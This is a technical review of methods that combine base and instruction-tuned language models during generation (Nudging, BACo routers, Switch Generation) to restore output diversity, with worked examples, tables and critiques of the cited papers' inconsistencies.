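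Two other studies have adapted parts of Nudging to recent models. One is *MoCo* (Feng, Bai and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for combining language models that was developed in part by one of Nudging's inventors. Feng and colleagues applied Nudging's rule to two groups of three models. The average score rose from 0.582 for the best single model to 0.625 in one group, and from 0.549 to 0.550 in the other. Every model in both groups had already been instruction-trained, so the results provide little evidence about pairing a base model with an aligned one. Feng and colleagues also state that they did not aim to reproduce earlier results.

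*Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also intervenes only at selected tokens, but uses a trained scoring model instead of the aligned model. In tests on Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B, choosing tokens by entropy was more reliable than choosing them at random, by position, or by the model's internal attention patterns. This supports how Nudging chooses where to intervene, and suggests that Nudging's weaker results on newer models come from the words it inserts.

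### The threshold and the inserted words

To choose γ, Fei and colleagues varied it from 0.1 to 0.9 for all three families on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The share of inserted tokens rose slowly with γ, and accuracy stayed high between 0.2 and 0.5. They recommend 0.3 or 0.4. For the benchmark results above, they used 0.4 for Llama-2 and 0.3 for the other two families because these values gave the best results. This choice slightly inflates the reported averages, but the effect is limited because accuracy changed little across nearby values. For open-ended requests, they raised γ to 0.4 for Gemma-2 and 0.5 for OLMo.

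It is unclear whether newer models are as tolerant of different thresholds. Gan and colleagues tried three thresholds with BlendIn on one difficult model pair, and accuracy on GSM8K was 25% at 0.3, 12% at 0.4 and 32% at 0.5. But elsewhere they report 29% for the same pair and method at 0.4, so the 12% may be a mistake.

Changing the threshold can greatly affect diversity even when it barely affects accuracy. The base model's top-1 probability for the summer destination is 0.30, so the base model chooses the state when γ is 0.2 and the aligned model chooses it when γ is 0.4. Both values are within or close to the range Fei and colleagues recommend, and a mathematics benchmark gives no reason to favour either. But under sampling, the chance that two answers name the same state is 22.5% if the base model chooses it and 92% if the aligned model does.

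On most benchmarks, about 10% of the final tokens came from the aligned model. For Gemma-2, the figure was about 5%. Fei and colleagues say the inserted words are mostly formatting, such as "Great" and "1.", or transitions, such as "In" and "Here", and that the base model supplies most of the facts and reasoning. They base this on examples and did not count the insertions by category. Their description also fits their benchmarks better than it would fit other tasks. A mathematics problem contains the facts and has one right answer, so the base model has few real choices left once the layout is settled. A request for a story or a travel suggestion leaves many choices open, and the base model can easily be uncertain about a name or a place.

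In one reported failure of Nudging, the task was to write a sentence of praise in which every word begins with Y. Llama-2-70B alone partly succeeded, producing words such as "young, yummy, yogic, yodeling" before it began repeating itself. With Nudging, it introduced the sentence politely and then wrote "You are a helpful assistant", which it had copied from the prompt. The inserted words supplied a good opening but stopped the model from following an instruction it had partly followed on its own.

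### Why the rule may reduce diversity

Fei and colleagues measured only quality. They used greedy decoding, which produces the same answer each time a prompt is run, whatever the switching rule, so their experiment couldn't detect a loss of diversity. Wang and colleagues note that such methods are designed to improve the base model's answers and don't address the variety that alignment removes. They later ran Nudging as a baseline in their diversity tests.

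Giving uncertain tokens to the aligned model can be expected to reduce diversity, because the positions below γ are those where the base model gives no token a high probability, and they hold a disproportionate share of its variety. Suppose an answer has 100 tokens, and the base model's entropy is 1.54 nats at 10 positions, as in the summer-trip example, and 0.22 at the other 90. The 10 uncertain positions then contribute 15.4 of the 35.2 nats, or 44%. If the aligned model takes over those positions with an entropy of 0.22 at each, the total falls by more than a third, to 22 nats.

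Some of that entropy comes from continuations that don't answer the request, such as advertisements, so losing it does no harm. The aligned model may also allow varied tokens at some of the positions it takes over, in which case the loss of variety is smaller than calculated.

Answers from Nudging can still differ when both models sample. The base model writes about 90% of the tokens, and small chances of a different choice add up. If its top-1 probability is 0.9 at each of 20 positions, the chance that it picks the most likely token every time is only 12%. However, these differences arise where the base model strongly prefers one token, and many of them will be rewordings or slips. The aligned model chooses the token where the base model gives several continuations similar probabilities.

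The insertions can also narrow what the base model writes afterwards. Nudging tends to insert the sort of cheerful opening that narrowed the base model's metaphors in Fortier and colleagues' experiment, so the base model may have lost some of its variety by the time it is confident enough to write.

The base model can end up contributing nothing to the response. When OLMo-7B was asked for a sentence of Y-words, its top-1 probability was below the threshold at every token. The 1B aligned model therefore wrote the whole response, "Yay! You've completed you're task with delight", exactly as it had when working alone. Sampling repeatedly on such a prompt would give only the small aligned model's diversity. An open-ended request with many good answers is also likely to keep the base model uncertain, so the rule intervenes most on the prompts where the base model could add the most variety.

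Hu and colleagues describe a high-entropy position as one with several plausible paths, some of which may be misaligned. Nudging is designed to avoid the misaligned paths. If most of the paths are good, high entropy is a reason to let the base model choose.

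## Giving uncertain tokens to the base model

BACo, short for Base-Aligned Model Collaboration, lets the base model write where it is uncertain and the aligned model write everywhere else. Wang and colleagues presented it at ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. They took the idea of switching from Nudging, but they wanted to improve variety as well as quality, so they read a low top-1 probability as a sign that the text could reasonably continue in several ways. The simplest version, BACo-P, follows this rule:

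w = 1 if max P_base(y | c) < γ, and w = 0 otherwise

BACo's rule is Nudging's rule with the inequality reversed, so the two always pick different models given the same text and threshold. Under BACo, the aligned model writes the whole answer when γ is 0. When γ is 1, the base model writes nearly everything after the first token, which always comes from the aligned model.

### The two rules side by side

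The table applies both rules at γ = 0.4 to the two versions of the running example and to two other invented positions.

| Position | Base model's top-1 probability | Nudging | BACo-P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a state for the summer trip | 0.30 | Aligned model writes, 1.25 effective choices | Base model writes, 4.7 effective choices |
| Starting an answer or continuing a web page | 0.30 | Aligned model almost always starts an answer | Base model may write an advertisement |
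| Completing "Zion National Park" | 0.97 | Base model writes "Park" | Aligned model writes "Park" |
| Base model strongly favours a token that the aligned model would not write | 0.90 | Base model's token goes in | Aligned model's token goes in |

BACo does better at the first position and Nudging at the second. At the third, the choice of model makes no difference. At the fourth, BACo can correct a confident mistake by the base model that Nudging would keep.

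The rules also distribute variety differently within an answer. In the earlier 100-token answer, Nudging left 22 nats of entropy, of which only 2.2 came from the 10 uncertain positions. Under BACo, the base model writes the tokens at those positions, which preserves its 15.4 nats there, and the aligned model writes the other 90. If the aligned model's entropy is 0.1 nats per token, the total is 24.4. The totals are similar, but the uncertain positions, where the base model had several continuations of similar probability, account for 63% of the entropy under BACo and 10% under Nudging.

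Giving uncertain tokens to the base model loses some of the aligned model's improvements. Nudging reports that over 80% of the shifted positions for Llama-2-70B on mathematics problems had a top-1 probability below 0.5. With γ at 0.5, BACo-P would give all of these positions to the base model, including many where the aligned model's choice was better. This may do less harm than the 80% figure implies, because a token that ranks fourth for the base model isn't necessarily better than the three above it. Those higher-ranked tokens will often be suitable too once the aligned model has set the topic and tone.

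With BACo, Wang and colleagues want the aligned model to take over where accuracy and fluency matter, and the base model to write where the text can vary. For the sample prompt "Name one reputed job", seven of the ten answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct name data scientist and the other three name pilot. The first ten BACo answers name eight different jobs, including police officer, nurse anaesthetist and cook in a Michelin-starred restaurant. They all begin with "One reputed job is", as the aligned model's answers do, and vary afterwards.

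But a later BACo answer reads "One reputed job is: Click here for more information". The samples don't mark which model wrote which words, though this wording is typical of a base model continuing a web page. It is the advertisement problem from the second row of the table, and it occurred well after the first token. The researchers chose this prompt for illustration, so the samples don't show how often either result occurs.

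### The threshold as a control

BACo's users can change the threshold γ to suit the task, setting it low for a factual request and higher for brainstorming. Wang and colleagues suggest that an application could offer this setting as a slider.

The paper illustrates the effect with the prompt "Tell me a story in five sentences about a girl and her dog", using BACo-P and greedy decoding. The sentence counts here exclude the line that introduces the story.

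| γ | Tokens | Sentences | Story |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (base model only) | 46 | 4 | Mary and her dog Spot go to the park and play with a ball |
| 0.9 | 45 | 3 | Mary and Spot, "who was very friendly", go to the park |
| 0.6 | 59 | 4 | Mary walks Spot in the park and sees a boy, John, playing with a ball |
| 0.3 | 85 | 5 | Lily walks Max, a golden retriever, at sunset and joins a man playing with a ball |
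| 0.1 | 150 | 5 | Sarah sits on a porch at sunset with Max, whom she rescued from a shelter |
| 0.0 (aligned model only) | 146 | 5 | Lily and Max find a hidden clearing full of wildflowers |

As γ falls, the stories get longer and more detailed, and at 0.3 and below they have the five sentences requested in the prompt. At 0.9 and 0.6, the story stops before anything happens.

The table shows little about diversity, because greedy decoding produces only one story per setting. The base model's story, which begins "Once upon a time there was a girl named Mary", is also the most conventional of the six. A base model's most likely continuation can easily be a cliché. Its variety comes from the probability it assigns to other continuations, so the variety appears only when the program samples.

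Greedy decoding does make it possible to work out where some of the handoffs occurred. Each model always produces the same token after the same text. So if two stories are identical up to some point and then differ, different models must have written the next token, and the base model's top-1 probability there must lie between the two thresholds. Comparing the stories in this way gives five such positions:

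| Text up to this point | Base model writes | Aligned model writes | Base model's top-1 probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Here is a story about a girl and her dog" | a full stop | a colon | 0.3 to 0.6 |
| The same line, followed by a colon | "The" | "Lily" | below 0.1 |
| "The sun was setting" | a full stop | "over" | 0.1 to 0.3 |
| "who was very friendly. One day Mary" | "and" | "was" | 0.6 to 0.9 |
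| "She had a dog named Spot" | a full stop | "who" | 0.9 or higher |

In three of the five cases, the base model wrote a full stop. Punctuation has no subject matter, but it can still determine what kind of text comes next. The first full stop seems to have had the largest effect. After it, the story became a fairy tale about Mary and Spot at every setting, whereas after the colon it opened with either a sunset or Lily.

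In the last row, the base model gave the full stop a probability of at least 0.9, but the aligned model still continued the sentence. The two models can therefore differ even where the base model is confident, as in the fourth row of the earlier comparison. The continuation added length but hardly corrected a mistake.

The share of tokens that the base model writes depends on the prompt as well as on γ. On the mathematics problems in the Nudging study, Llama-2-70B's top-1 probability fell below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, so on similar text BACo-P with γ at 0.5 would take about one token in nine from the base model. The base model is uncertain more often on open-ended prompts, so it writes more of the answer at the same γ. This is mostly desirable, since such prompts have more good answers. But on a prompt like the request for a sentence of Y-words, where OLMo-7B was uncertain at every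 token, the base model would probably write almost the whole answer under BACo-P.

### Other signals for the router

BACo-P is one of a family of routers. Six of them compare a threshold with a number computed from one or both next-token distributions:

| Router | The base model writes when | Value for the summer destination |
|---|---|---|
| -P | max P_base < γ | 0.30 |
| -P-A | max P_aligned < γ | 0.96 |
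| -H | H_base > γ | 1.54 nats |
| -H-A | H_aligned > γ | 0.22 nats |
| -PR | max P_base / max P_aligned < γ | 0.31 |
| -HR | H_base / H_aligned > γ | 6.9 |

Raising γ gives more tokens to the base model in routers that use probabilities, but fewer in routers that use entropy, H. The paper's main text omits the minus sign from the entropy formula. As printed, the formula would make entropy negative, so the base model would never generate a token in the entropy routers.

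Unlike entropy, the top-1 probability doesn't depend on how the remaining probability is spread across other tokens. For example, a base model might give one token a probability of 0.45 and divide the other 0.55 among a hundred tokens. With γ at 0.4, BACo-P gives that position to the aligned model, although the position has far higher entropy than the summer destination. BACo-H would give the position to the base model at any entropy threshold low enough to do the same for the summer destination.

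Alignment makes a model confident at most positions, so routers that use the aligned model's distribution get little information about where other good continuations exist. For the summer destination, -P-A switches to the base model only if γ is above 0.96, and at that level it also switches at many positions where the aligned model's near-certainty is justified. Wang and colleagues found that the aligned model's values were less distinctive than the base model's, and that routers using the aligned model's values were less effective.

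The ratio routers, -PR and -HR, come closer to detecting a loss of diversity. Suppose the base model's top-1 probability is 0.30 at one position and the aligned model's is 0.35. BACo-P with γ at 0.4 uses the base model for that token, although the aligned model has nearly as much variety there. The ratio of the base model's probability to the aligned model's is 0.86, so -PR with γ at 0.5 uses the aligned model. In the summer destination example, the ratio is 0.31, so -PR uses the base model. But neither ratio can distinguish good continuations from advertisements. The published comparison of routers on NoveltyBench also omits -PR and -HR, so the case for them remains theoretical.

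Two other routers choose between the models based on the type of the next token. BACo-PUNC gives punctuation and formatting, such as line breaks, to the aligned model. BACo-FC gives function words such as "and" and "if" to the aligned model and content words to the base model. Both are based on the finding that base and aligned models often differ on stylistic tokens. The paper also cites work on how certain word types, especially verbs, shape the narrative in stories.

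These routers need only the models' predicted tokens, so they can work with commercial services that don't reveal probabilities. BACo-FC also needs software that identifies parts of speech, which makes it slower. Neither rule has a threshold, so used alone, neither has an equivalent of the γ slider. Function words are also an imperfect guide to style because they can affect meaning. For example, changing "a week in Maine" to "a week near Maine" changes where the user should stay.

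BACo-JUDGE uses another aligned model to make the decision. The base model writes only if the judge rates the next token as open to variation and the base model's proposed continuation as reasonable. In principle, the second condition could exclude the advertisement but allow Utah, which no threshold on the two distributions can do. The judge's prompt contains eleven worked examples. For instance, the answer is Yes after "One UFC fighter is", because many names would be valid, and No after "The capital of France is", because only one continuation would be.

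However, the published prompt covers only the first condition, and its instructions are contradictory. The opening question is whether the next word is predictable with high confidence, and the judge must give two alternative completions if it answers No, but in the worked examples the answer is Yes when several words are valid. The judge's performance with this prompt is therefore a poor test of whether a language model could make the decision well.

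BACo-RAND is a control that uses the base model for each token with probability γ, regardless of the text. If a router based on uncertainty did no better than BACo-RAND, its gains would come from mixing the two models rather than from choosing which tokens to give the base model.

All of these routers look only one token ahead. Wang and colleagues mention that a router could instead examine the next several words or the next sentence. This might help with the advertisement problem, since a few words are often enough to tell an advertisement from an answer. But the program would have to generate text that it might then discard.

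### Combining the rules

A router can contain several rules in a fixed order. The paper's Algorithm 1 generates an answer as follows:

1. The aligned model writes the first token.
2. At the end of each word, the program applies the router's first rule. The rule selects the base model, selects the aligned model, or makes no decision.
3. If the rule makes no decision, the program applies the next one. The last rule always selects a model.
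4. The program samples from that model's distribution, and the same model continues until the word is complete.
5. The program repeats steps 2 to 4 until the answer ends, with the aligned model controlling when it may end.

The names list the rules in the reverse of the order in which they are applied. For example, BACo-P-PUNC, which performed best overall on NoveltyBench, applies the punctuation rule first and the probability rule second.

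The paper describes this router in two incompatible ways. According to the main text, BACo-PUNC sends punctuation to the aligned model, and a combined router uses the probability rule when the first rule does not apply. The base model then writes only if the next token is not punctuation *and* its top-1 probability is below γ. According to the appendix, the base model writes when "any one" of these conditions holds, which would let it write every word, whatever the value of γ.

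Algorithm 1 fits both descriptions because a rule can select either model. It produces the main text's version if the punctuation rule selects the aligned model for punctuation and otherwise makes no decision, and the appendix's version if the rule selects the base model for words and otherwise makes no decision.

An invented trace of five tokens from "You could spend a week in Utah, hiking in Zion National Park." shows the difference. It uses γ = 0.4 and assumes that both models predict punctuation at the two punctuation marks and words elsewhere.

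| Next token | Base model's top-1 probability | BACo-P | BACo-P-PUNC, main text | BACo-P-PUNC, appendix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utah | 0.30 | Base | Base | Base |
| comma | 0.35 | Base | Aligned | Base |
| hiking | 0.12 | Base | Base | Base |
| Park | 0.97 | Aligned | Aligned | Base |
| full stop | 0.45 | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |

In the main text's version, the base model chooses the state and the activity, while the aligned model writes the punctuation and the predictable word. In the appendix's version, the base model writes everything except the full stop. If γ falls to 0, the main text's version gives all five tokens to the aligned model, but the appendix's version still gives "Utah", "hiking" and "Park" to the base model, so the threshold in that version would control little besides punctuation.

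The researchers probably ran the main text's version. They present γ as a way to adjust the balance between the two models, which the appendix's wording would hardly allow. They also found that the base model's share fell during an answer. Under the appendix's wording, it would stay high throughout, unless punctuation became much more common towards the end.

The appendix's list has other apparent slips. Its entry for BACo-P-FC sends function words to the base model, the reverse of the BACo-FC rule, and its entry for BACo-H-PUNC gives the probability rule instead of the entropy rule. Replacing "any one" with "both" in the entry for BACo-P-PUNC would make it match the main text. This evidence is indirect, so anyone reimplementing the router should check the order of the conditions in the released code.

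The descriptions also differ on which model's prediction is checked for punctuation. In the main text, the rule depends on the aligned model's top token. In the appendix, BACo-PUNC lets the base model write only if neither model's next token is punctuation. Both versions would have had the aligned model write the colon in the girl-and-dog story, because both models predicted punctuation there. But after "The sun was setting", the base model predicted a full stop and the aligned model predicted "over". With γ at 0.3, the main text's version would have let the base model end the sentence, while the appendix's version would have let the aligned model continue it.

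### How the base model's share changes

Wang and colleagues recorded which model wrote each token under BACo-P-PUNC on three kinds of task: short open-ended requests, conversations, and stories based on film synopses. On all three, the base model wrote a large share of the tokens at the start, but its share fell and handoffs became less frequent as the answer continued. They attribute this to the models becoming more confident as the text grows, so the top-1 probability falls below γ less often. This agrees with the earlier measurements on Llama-2, in which the base model's probability for the aligned model's tokens rose through the answer.

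This pattern may be useful for stories. The opening introduces the characters, setting and conflict, which affect everything that follows. By the end, the plot has to resolve what the story has already established, so a surprising word is more likely to damage it.

Lists are different because each item can be a new choice. If a user asks for five summer trips, there are as many good answers for the fifth destination as for the first. But after four items in the same format, the base model may have become confident about how the list continues. Suppose its top-1 probability for the destination rises from 0.30 in the first item to 0.45 in the fifth. With γ at 0.4, the base model chooses the first destination and the aligned model chooses the fifth. Ten such lists could start with different destinations and still end with similar ones. The researchers propose, but have not tested, a threshold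 that changes with position. In this example, raising γ to 0.5 by the fifth item would return the choice to the base model.

The recorded averages don't establish that this happens in practice. Each average covers every token at a given distance from the start of the answer, and most tokens in a list belong to the descriptions of its items. The base model's share could fall because those descriptions become predictable, even if it still chose every destination. The averages at later positions also include only the longer answers. Answers with more text from the base model tend to end sooner, so part of the decline may come from those answers dropping out. Measuring the base model's share at the first content word of each item would show whether the later items lose their variety.

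## Choosing which two models to pair

Nudging pairs a large base model with a small aligned one, while BACo pairs two versions of the same model, both the same size. Other pairs are possible because a router only needs two models that can continue the same text.

### Size and family

Fei and colleagues ran a scaling study with Gemma-2 on GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge. Using a larger base model alone raised accuracy substantially, while using a larger aligned model alone barely improved it. They take this as further evidence that alignment adds only minor abilities. But Gemma-2's base model generated about 95% of the tokens, so its size was likely to matter more in any case.

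The two models can also come from different families, because Nudging inserts whole words and doesn't need a shared list of tokens. Fei and colleagues paired Gemma-2-27B with small aligned models from two older families. Gemma-2-27B alone scored 6.7% on GSM8K and 17.7% on MMLU. The table also includes their result for a partner from Gemma's own family (scores in percent).

| Aligned partner | GSM8K, partner alone | GSM8K, pair | MMLU, partner alone | MMLU, pair |
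|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 14.1 | 43.3 | 49.8 | 64.4 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | 25.5 | 65.3 | 40.9 | 67.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63.8 | 74.6 | 57.5 | 66.8 |

Paired with Llama-2-7B-chat, the base model Gemma-2-27B beat Llama-2-70B-chat, which scored 48.5% on GSM8K and 57.4% on MMLU. An old aligned model can therefore make a newer base model usable before anyone has aligned it. The gain is less impressive next to the aligned Gemma-2-2B, which scored 63.8% on GSM8K, almost as much as the 27B and 7B pair.

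The choice of partner made little difference on MMLU but changed the score by 31 points on GSM8K, where the pairs ranked in the same order as the partners did alone. So a small aligned model may be enough, but it matters which one. The table can't show whether Gemma-2-2B was the best partner because it came from the same family or because it was better at mathematics.

These results don't carry over to BACo, where the aligned model generates the tokens wherever the base model is confident. At moderate thresholds those tokens are often most of the answer, so a small aligned model would lower its quality. A small base model could introduce factual errors, though it seems a better choice because it is meant to supply only the tokens that can vary. The router relies on the base model's uncertainty, and a small model is also uncertain about facts it hasn't learned. If asked for the largest national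 park in Utah, it might spread its probability over several parks, and BACo-P would then take the answer from it. None of these studies has tested BACo with models of unequal size.

Wang and colleagues tested BACo on a second model family, Olmo 2. The table compares Coverage on NoveltyBench. Coverage is the area under a method's curve of diversity against quality as the method's settings vary.

| Method | Llama-3-8B | Olmo2-7B |
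|---|---|---|
| Aligned model alone, at varying temperatures | 0.200 | 0.209 |
| Nudging | 0.176 | 0.281 |
| BACo-P-PUNC | 0.474 | 0.236 |

On Olmo 2, Nudging had higher Coverage than BACo, although the paper says that BACo consistently outperformed the baselines. BACo led on the paper's other summary measure, the share of the best available trade-offs that each method supplies, by 44.0% to Nudging's 5.5%. BACo's large lead in Coverage on Llama 3 may therefore depend partly on that particular pair of models, and two model families are too few to show what makes a pair suitable.

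The benefit extends to larger models. With Llama-3.1-70B, Wang and colleagues compared BACo with min-p, a sampling rule that drops tokens much less likely than the most likely one. They set BACo's threshold so that both methods had the same average reward score. About 15% of BACo's generations fell in the range the researchers count as genuinely diverse, compared with 8% for min-p and 5% for ordinary nucleus sampling. Most of BACo's answers were still fairly similar to one another.

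### Why two aligned models are not enough

Wang and colleagues tested whether BACo's gains depend on the base model or would come from combining any two models, since any two will differ on some tokens. They ran the same router, BACo-P-PUNC, on two aligned models, and coverage on NoveltyBench fell from 0.474 to 0.014. On the measures of semantic diversity alone, it fell from 0.452 to 0.006. The paper lists the models as Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.2-11B, presumably meaning their Instruct versions.

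The pair's coverage score of 0.014 shows that changing the router's threshold gave users almost no extra diversity. It doesn't show that the answers were bad. Coverage counts only diversity above the level that Llama-3-8B-Instruct reaches at a temperature of 1, and it discards results whose quality is higher than that model's, so a pair could give excellent answers and still score close to zero. A single aligned model scored 0.200, but the researchers varied its temperature, which can spread out its distribution, while they varied only the threshold for the pair.

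The summer-trip example shows why. Suppose one aligned model gives Maine a probability of 0.96 and another gives Utah 0.96. A threshold rule always makes the same decision after the same text, so every answer that reaches "You could spend a week in" gets its next word from the same model. If that is the second model, nearly all the answers recommend Utah instead of Maine. Although the models favor different states, the effective number of choices is still 1.25.

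A router that picked between the two models by coin toss would do better, with 2.3 effective choices, but almost all the answers would still name one of two states. The base model alone has 4.7 effective choices. A partner model must have diverse outputs itself, because combining two narrow distributions adds little diversity even when they differ.

This argument applies to aligned models from any family, but the experiment covers only one pair, both from Meta's Llama 3 series. Models from different developers might differ more often in how they begin an answer, and different openings could lead to different recommendations later.

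### Checkpoints from the middle of training

Each stage of alignment also produces a checkpoint, a partly aligned version of the model. Wang and colleagues suggest that some checkpoints might make better partners, but leave the idea for future work. The best evidence about which checkpoints to try comes from Karouzos and colleagues, although they did not combine models during generation.

The study compared 13 versions of the 7B Olmo 3 model on 15 tasks, including summarisation, programming, story-writing and questions on contested topics. It measured lexical diversity, semantic diversity, how often answers contradict one another, and the Vendi score, which estimates the effective number of different answers.

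The 13 versions are the base model, three stages of Think, three stages of Instruct, and six RL-Zero models. Think reasons at length before answering, while Instruct answers directly. The RL-Zero models went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives the share of the base model's diversity that remained after each stage, measured by how much outputs differ in meaning and averaged over the 15 tasks. The intermediate figures come from adding up the reported losses.

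| Version | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference optimisation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | stage skipped | stage skipped | 93% |

Think and Instruct ended up with similar diversity but lost it at different stages. Think lost 62% of its diversity during supervised fine-tuning on about 2.3 million reasoning examples written by only two other models. The developers built Instruct by fine-tuning this checkpoint again on 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. That recovered part of the lost diversity, but preference optimisation then removed much of that gain.

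Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the data and recommend drawing training examples from many models. This is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because Instruct's supervised stage was also a second round of fine-tuning and used examples with the written reasoning removed.

They tested whether the reasoning format was responsible by inserting an empty reasoning section at the start of Think's response, so that the model went directly to its answer. The diversity of the final answers barely changed, while accuracy fell by 18% on GSM8K and 32% on a set of programming problems. The largest recovery they mention was on stories, where the average distance in meaning rose by 0.046, a small part of what training had removed. They conclude that the loss of diversity comes from the model's weights, not the chain-of-thought format.

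Turning off a reasoning model's chain of thought therefore won't make it a more diverse partner. The paper also claims that the collapse "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", but its experiment can't support this because it tested only one change to the output of a single model. BACo adds a second model, which may still have the diversity the first one lost.

The stage results suggest a supervised checkpoint is worth trying as the more diverse partner, but only in some families. Instruct's supervised checkpoint keeps 62% of the base model's diversity, while the finished Instruct model keeps 34%. The checkpoint has also learned to answer questions, so it should be less likely than a base model to continue with an advertisement. But Think's supervised checkpoint is no more diverse than the finished Think model, so pairing those two would be much like pairing two aligned models.

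A supervised checkpoint could also replace the aligned model and be paired with an ordinary base model. The tokens that the aligned model normally writes would then keep some variety, but their quality would probably be somewhat lower. The threshold γ would need resetting whichever model the checkpoint replaces. If it replaces the base model, for example, its top-1 probabilities will probably be higher, so it would write fewer tokens at a γ of 0.4.

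RL-Zero is a less promising substitute for the base model. Its outputs are almost as diverse, but a language model judge preferred its stories to the base model's only about half the time, so the extra training brings little improvement.

A router needs a checkpoint whose uncertainty at a particular token indicates several good continuations. These percentages don't measure that, because they describe whole answers. None of the studies described so far has tested a supervised checkpoint in a two-model router designed to recover diversity. The closest experiment combines three checkpoints for a different purpose.

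### Three checkpoints taking turns

*Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced Switch Generation, in which a pretrained, a supervised and a fully aligned checkpoint take turns generating segments of one answer. Most of the paper's experiments use the 8B version of Tulu 3, which is built on Llama-3.1-8B. A fourth language model, the selector, takes as input the question and the answer so far, with each segment labeled by the model that generated it, and selects the model for the next segment.

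Feng and colleagues created the selector's training data as follows:

1. They generated part of an answer, picking a model at random for each segment.
2. Each of the three checkpoints wrote one possible next segment.
3. From each of these segments, they generated 32 continuations, again picking models at random.
4. They scored the results and averaged the scores for each candidate segment.
5. The checkpoint with the highest average became the correct choice for that question and partial answer.

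Fine-tuning on 10,000 examples per task trained the selector to predict the correct choice. During generation, each segment is 50 tokens long, and the aligned model always writes the first and last segments. A 512-token answer therefore has only about ten points where the model can change. Token-level routers can also learn from data, but they choose between models far more often.

The 18 datasets fall into three groups. Nine test abilities such as creativity, randomness and admitting uncertainty, where earlier research suggested that a base model might help. Five test reasoning, instruction following and safety, where alignment should help more. The other four test general and scientific knowledge, where the researchers had no clear expectation.

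Switch Generation scored best on 13 datasets, with an average relative gain of 12.9% over the other methods. A relative gain of this size can be a few percentage points. On TruthfulQA, for example, Switch Generation scored 39.2% and the best alternative scored 34.4%, a relative gain of 14%.

The selector is trained to improve task performance. Its training scores include accuracy, overlap with a reference answer, and reward, all of which rate one answer at a time, so the selector isn't trained to make several answers differ from one another.

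Two of the tests relate to diversity. On a test of variety in movie reviews, the base model scored 13.8, the supervised checkpoint 3.8 and the aligned model 0.9. Switch Generation scored 17.4 with a selector trained for that task. This may be because the program samples from the selector's output instead of always using the model it rates most probable, so the same text can go to different models on different runs.

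The second test measures how well a model produces random numbers, and lower scores are better. The base model scored 0.26, the aligned model 0.42 and the supervised checkpoint 0.90. A supervised checkpoint doesn't always score between the other two, which is another reason to measure its diversity before using it as a partner.

Feng and colleagues also compared the trained selector with random switching on five datasets. They write that training helped on all five, but on a test of representing different viewpoints, random switching scored 54.8 and the trained selector 53.2. Segments of 20 tokens raised the score on this test to 56.8 but lowered scores on the other four. Frequent switching may suit open-ended questions better than questions with one right answer, though the differences on the viewpoint test are small.

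The supervised checkpoint's contribution is less clear. On TruthfulQA, the aligned model alone scored 29.0%. Adding the base model raised this to 32.6%, and using all three checkpoints raised it to 34.0%, with the same general-purpose selector in both cases. Pairing the base and aligned models therefore gave most of the improvement on this dataset. The comparison measures only single-answer accuracy, so a supervised checkpoint might matter more or less for diversity.

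### Which base models are available

A base-aligned pair is possible only if the developer has published both checkpoints. The following families had suitable checkpoints for the experiments described so far:

| Family | Sizes used | Published checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | 8B, 70B | Base and Instruct |
| Tulu 3 | 8B | Supervised, preference-trained and final, with Llama 3.1 as the base |
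| Gemma 2 | 2B to 27B | Base and instruction-tuned |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 7B, 14B | Base and Instruct |
| Olmo 2 | 7B | Base and Instruct |
| Olmo 3 | 7B | Base and every later stage |

All of these families date from 2024 or 2025. Olmo 3 and Tulu 3 are the most useful for testing partly aligned partners, because their developers released the intermediate checkpoints. For a newer family, users need to check whether a base model is available at the size they want, since developers may release an assistant's weights without releasing its base model.

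If no matching base model exists, one from another family might work. The pairing of Gemma-2-27B with Llama-2-7B-chat shows that models from different families can continue each other's text. But in that pairing the model brought in from another family was the aligned one, and the researchers measured only accuracy. A base model from another family would have to supply varied continuations that also fit an answer written mostly by an unrelated aligned model, and none of these studies has tested that.

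## Carrying out a switch without breaking the text

A program that switches between two models has to join their output into one readable answer. The aligned model takes input formatted as a conversation, while the base model takes ordinary document text. The models may also divide text into different tokens, and they tend to stop in different places.

### Prompts and the first word

The two models need the user's request in different formats. An aligned model is trained on conversations in which special markers open and close every turn, a layout called a chat template. A base model has seen few of these markers, so it gets plain text. For open-ended requests, Fei and colleagues give the base model the sentence "You are a helpful assistant", followed by the label "Instruction:" and the request. Wang and colleagues also use a chat template for the aligned model and a plain text format for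 the base model, and they turn off tool use and reasoning mode in both.

The program adds the answer so far to the end of both models' prompts. In the chat template, it must put this partial answer after the marker that opens the assistant's turn and leave out the marker that closes it. Otherwise, the aligned model may treat the partial answer as a finished message and reply to it.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a similar problem in *Micro Language Models Enable Instant Responses*. In their system, a tiny model on a device such as a smartwatch writes the first four to eight words, and a large remote model writes the rest. By default, the large model would restate the opening or comment on it, so it is prompted to finish the fragment first and not to start again. In a study, 15 participants compared the joined answers with the large model's own. They rated the two equal in 49%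 of cases, preferred the joined answer in 28%, and preferred the large model's in 23%. An aligned model can therefore continue another model's sentence smoothly, although this system switches models only once per answer.

A base model often begins its answer with another label. In Fei and colleagues' examples, Llama-2-70B starts with "Answer:", Gemma-2-27B with "Response:" and OLMo-7B with "Output:". BACo avoids this by having the aligned model write the first token, regardless of what the router would have chosen. The program can't switch in the middle of a word, so the aligned model in effect writes the whole first word.

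Wang and colleagues justify this rule by saying that the two models disagree more at the start and that early tokens strongly affect the rest. The rule also keeps BACo-P from opening with an advertisement, as it otherwise might in the running example. But it protects only one word, and an aligned opening may also make what follows less diverse.

Wang and colleagues credit this rule to Nudging, but Nudging's published algorithm doesn't contain it. The algorithm applies the γ threshold to the first position as it does to every other. The result is often the same, because the base model tends to be uncertain at the start.

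### Why a switch waits for the end of a word

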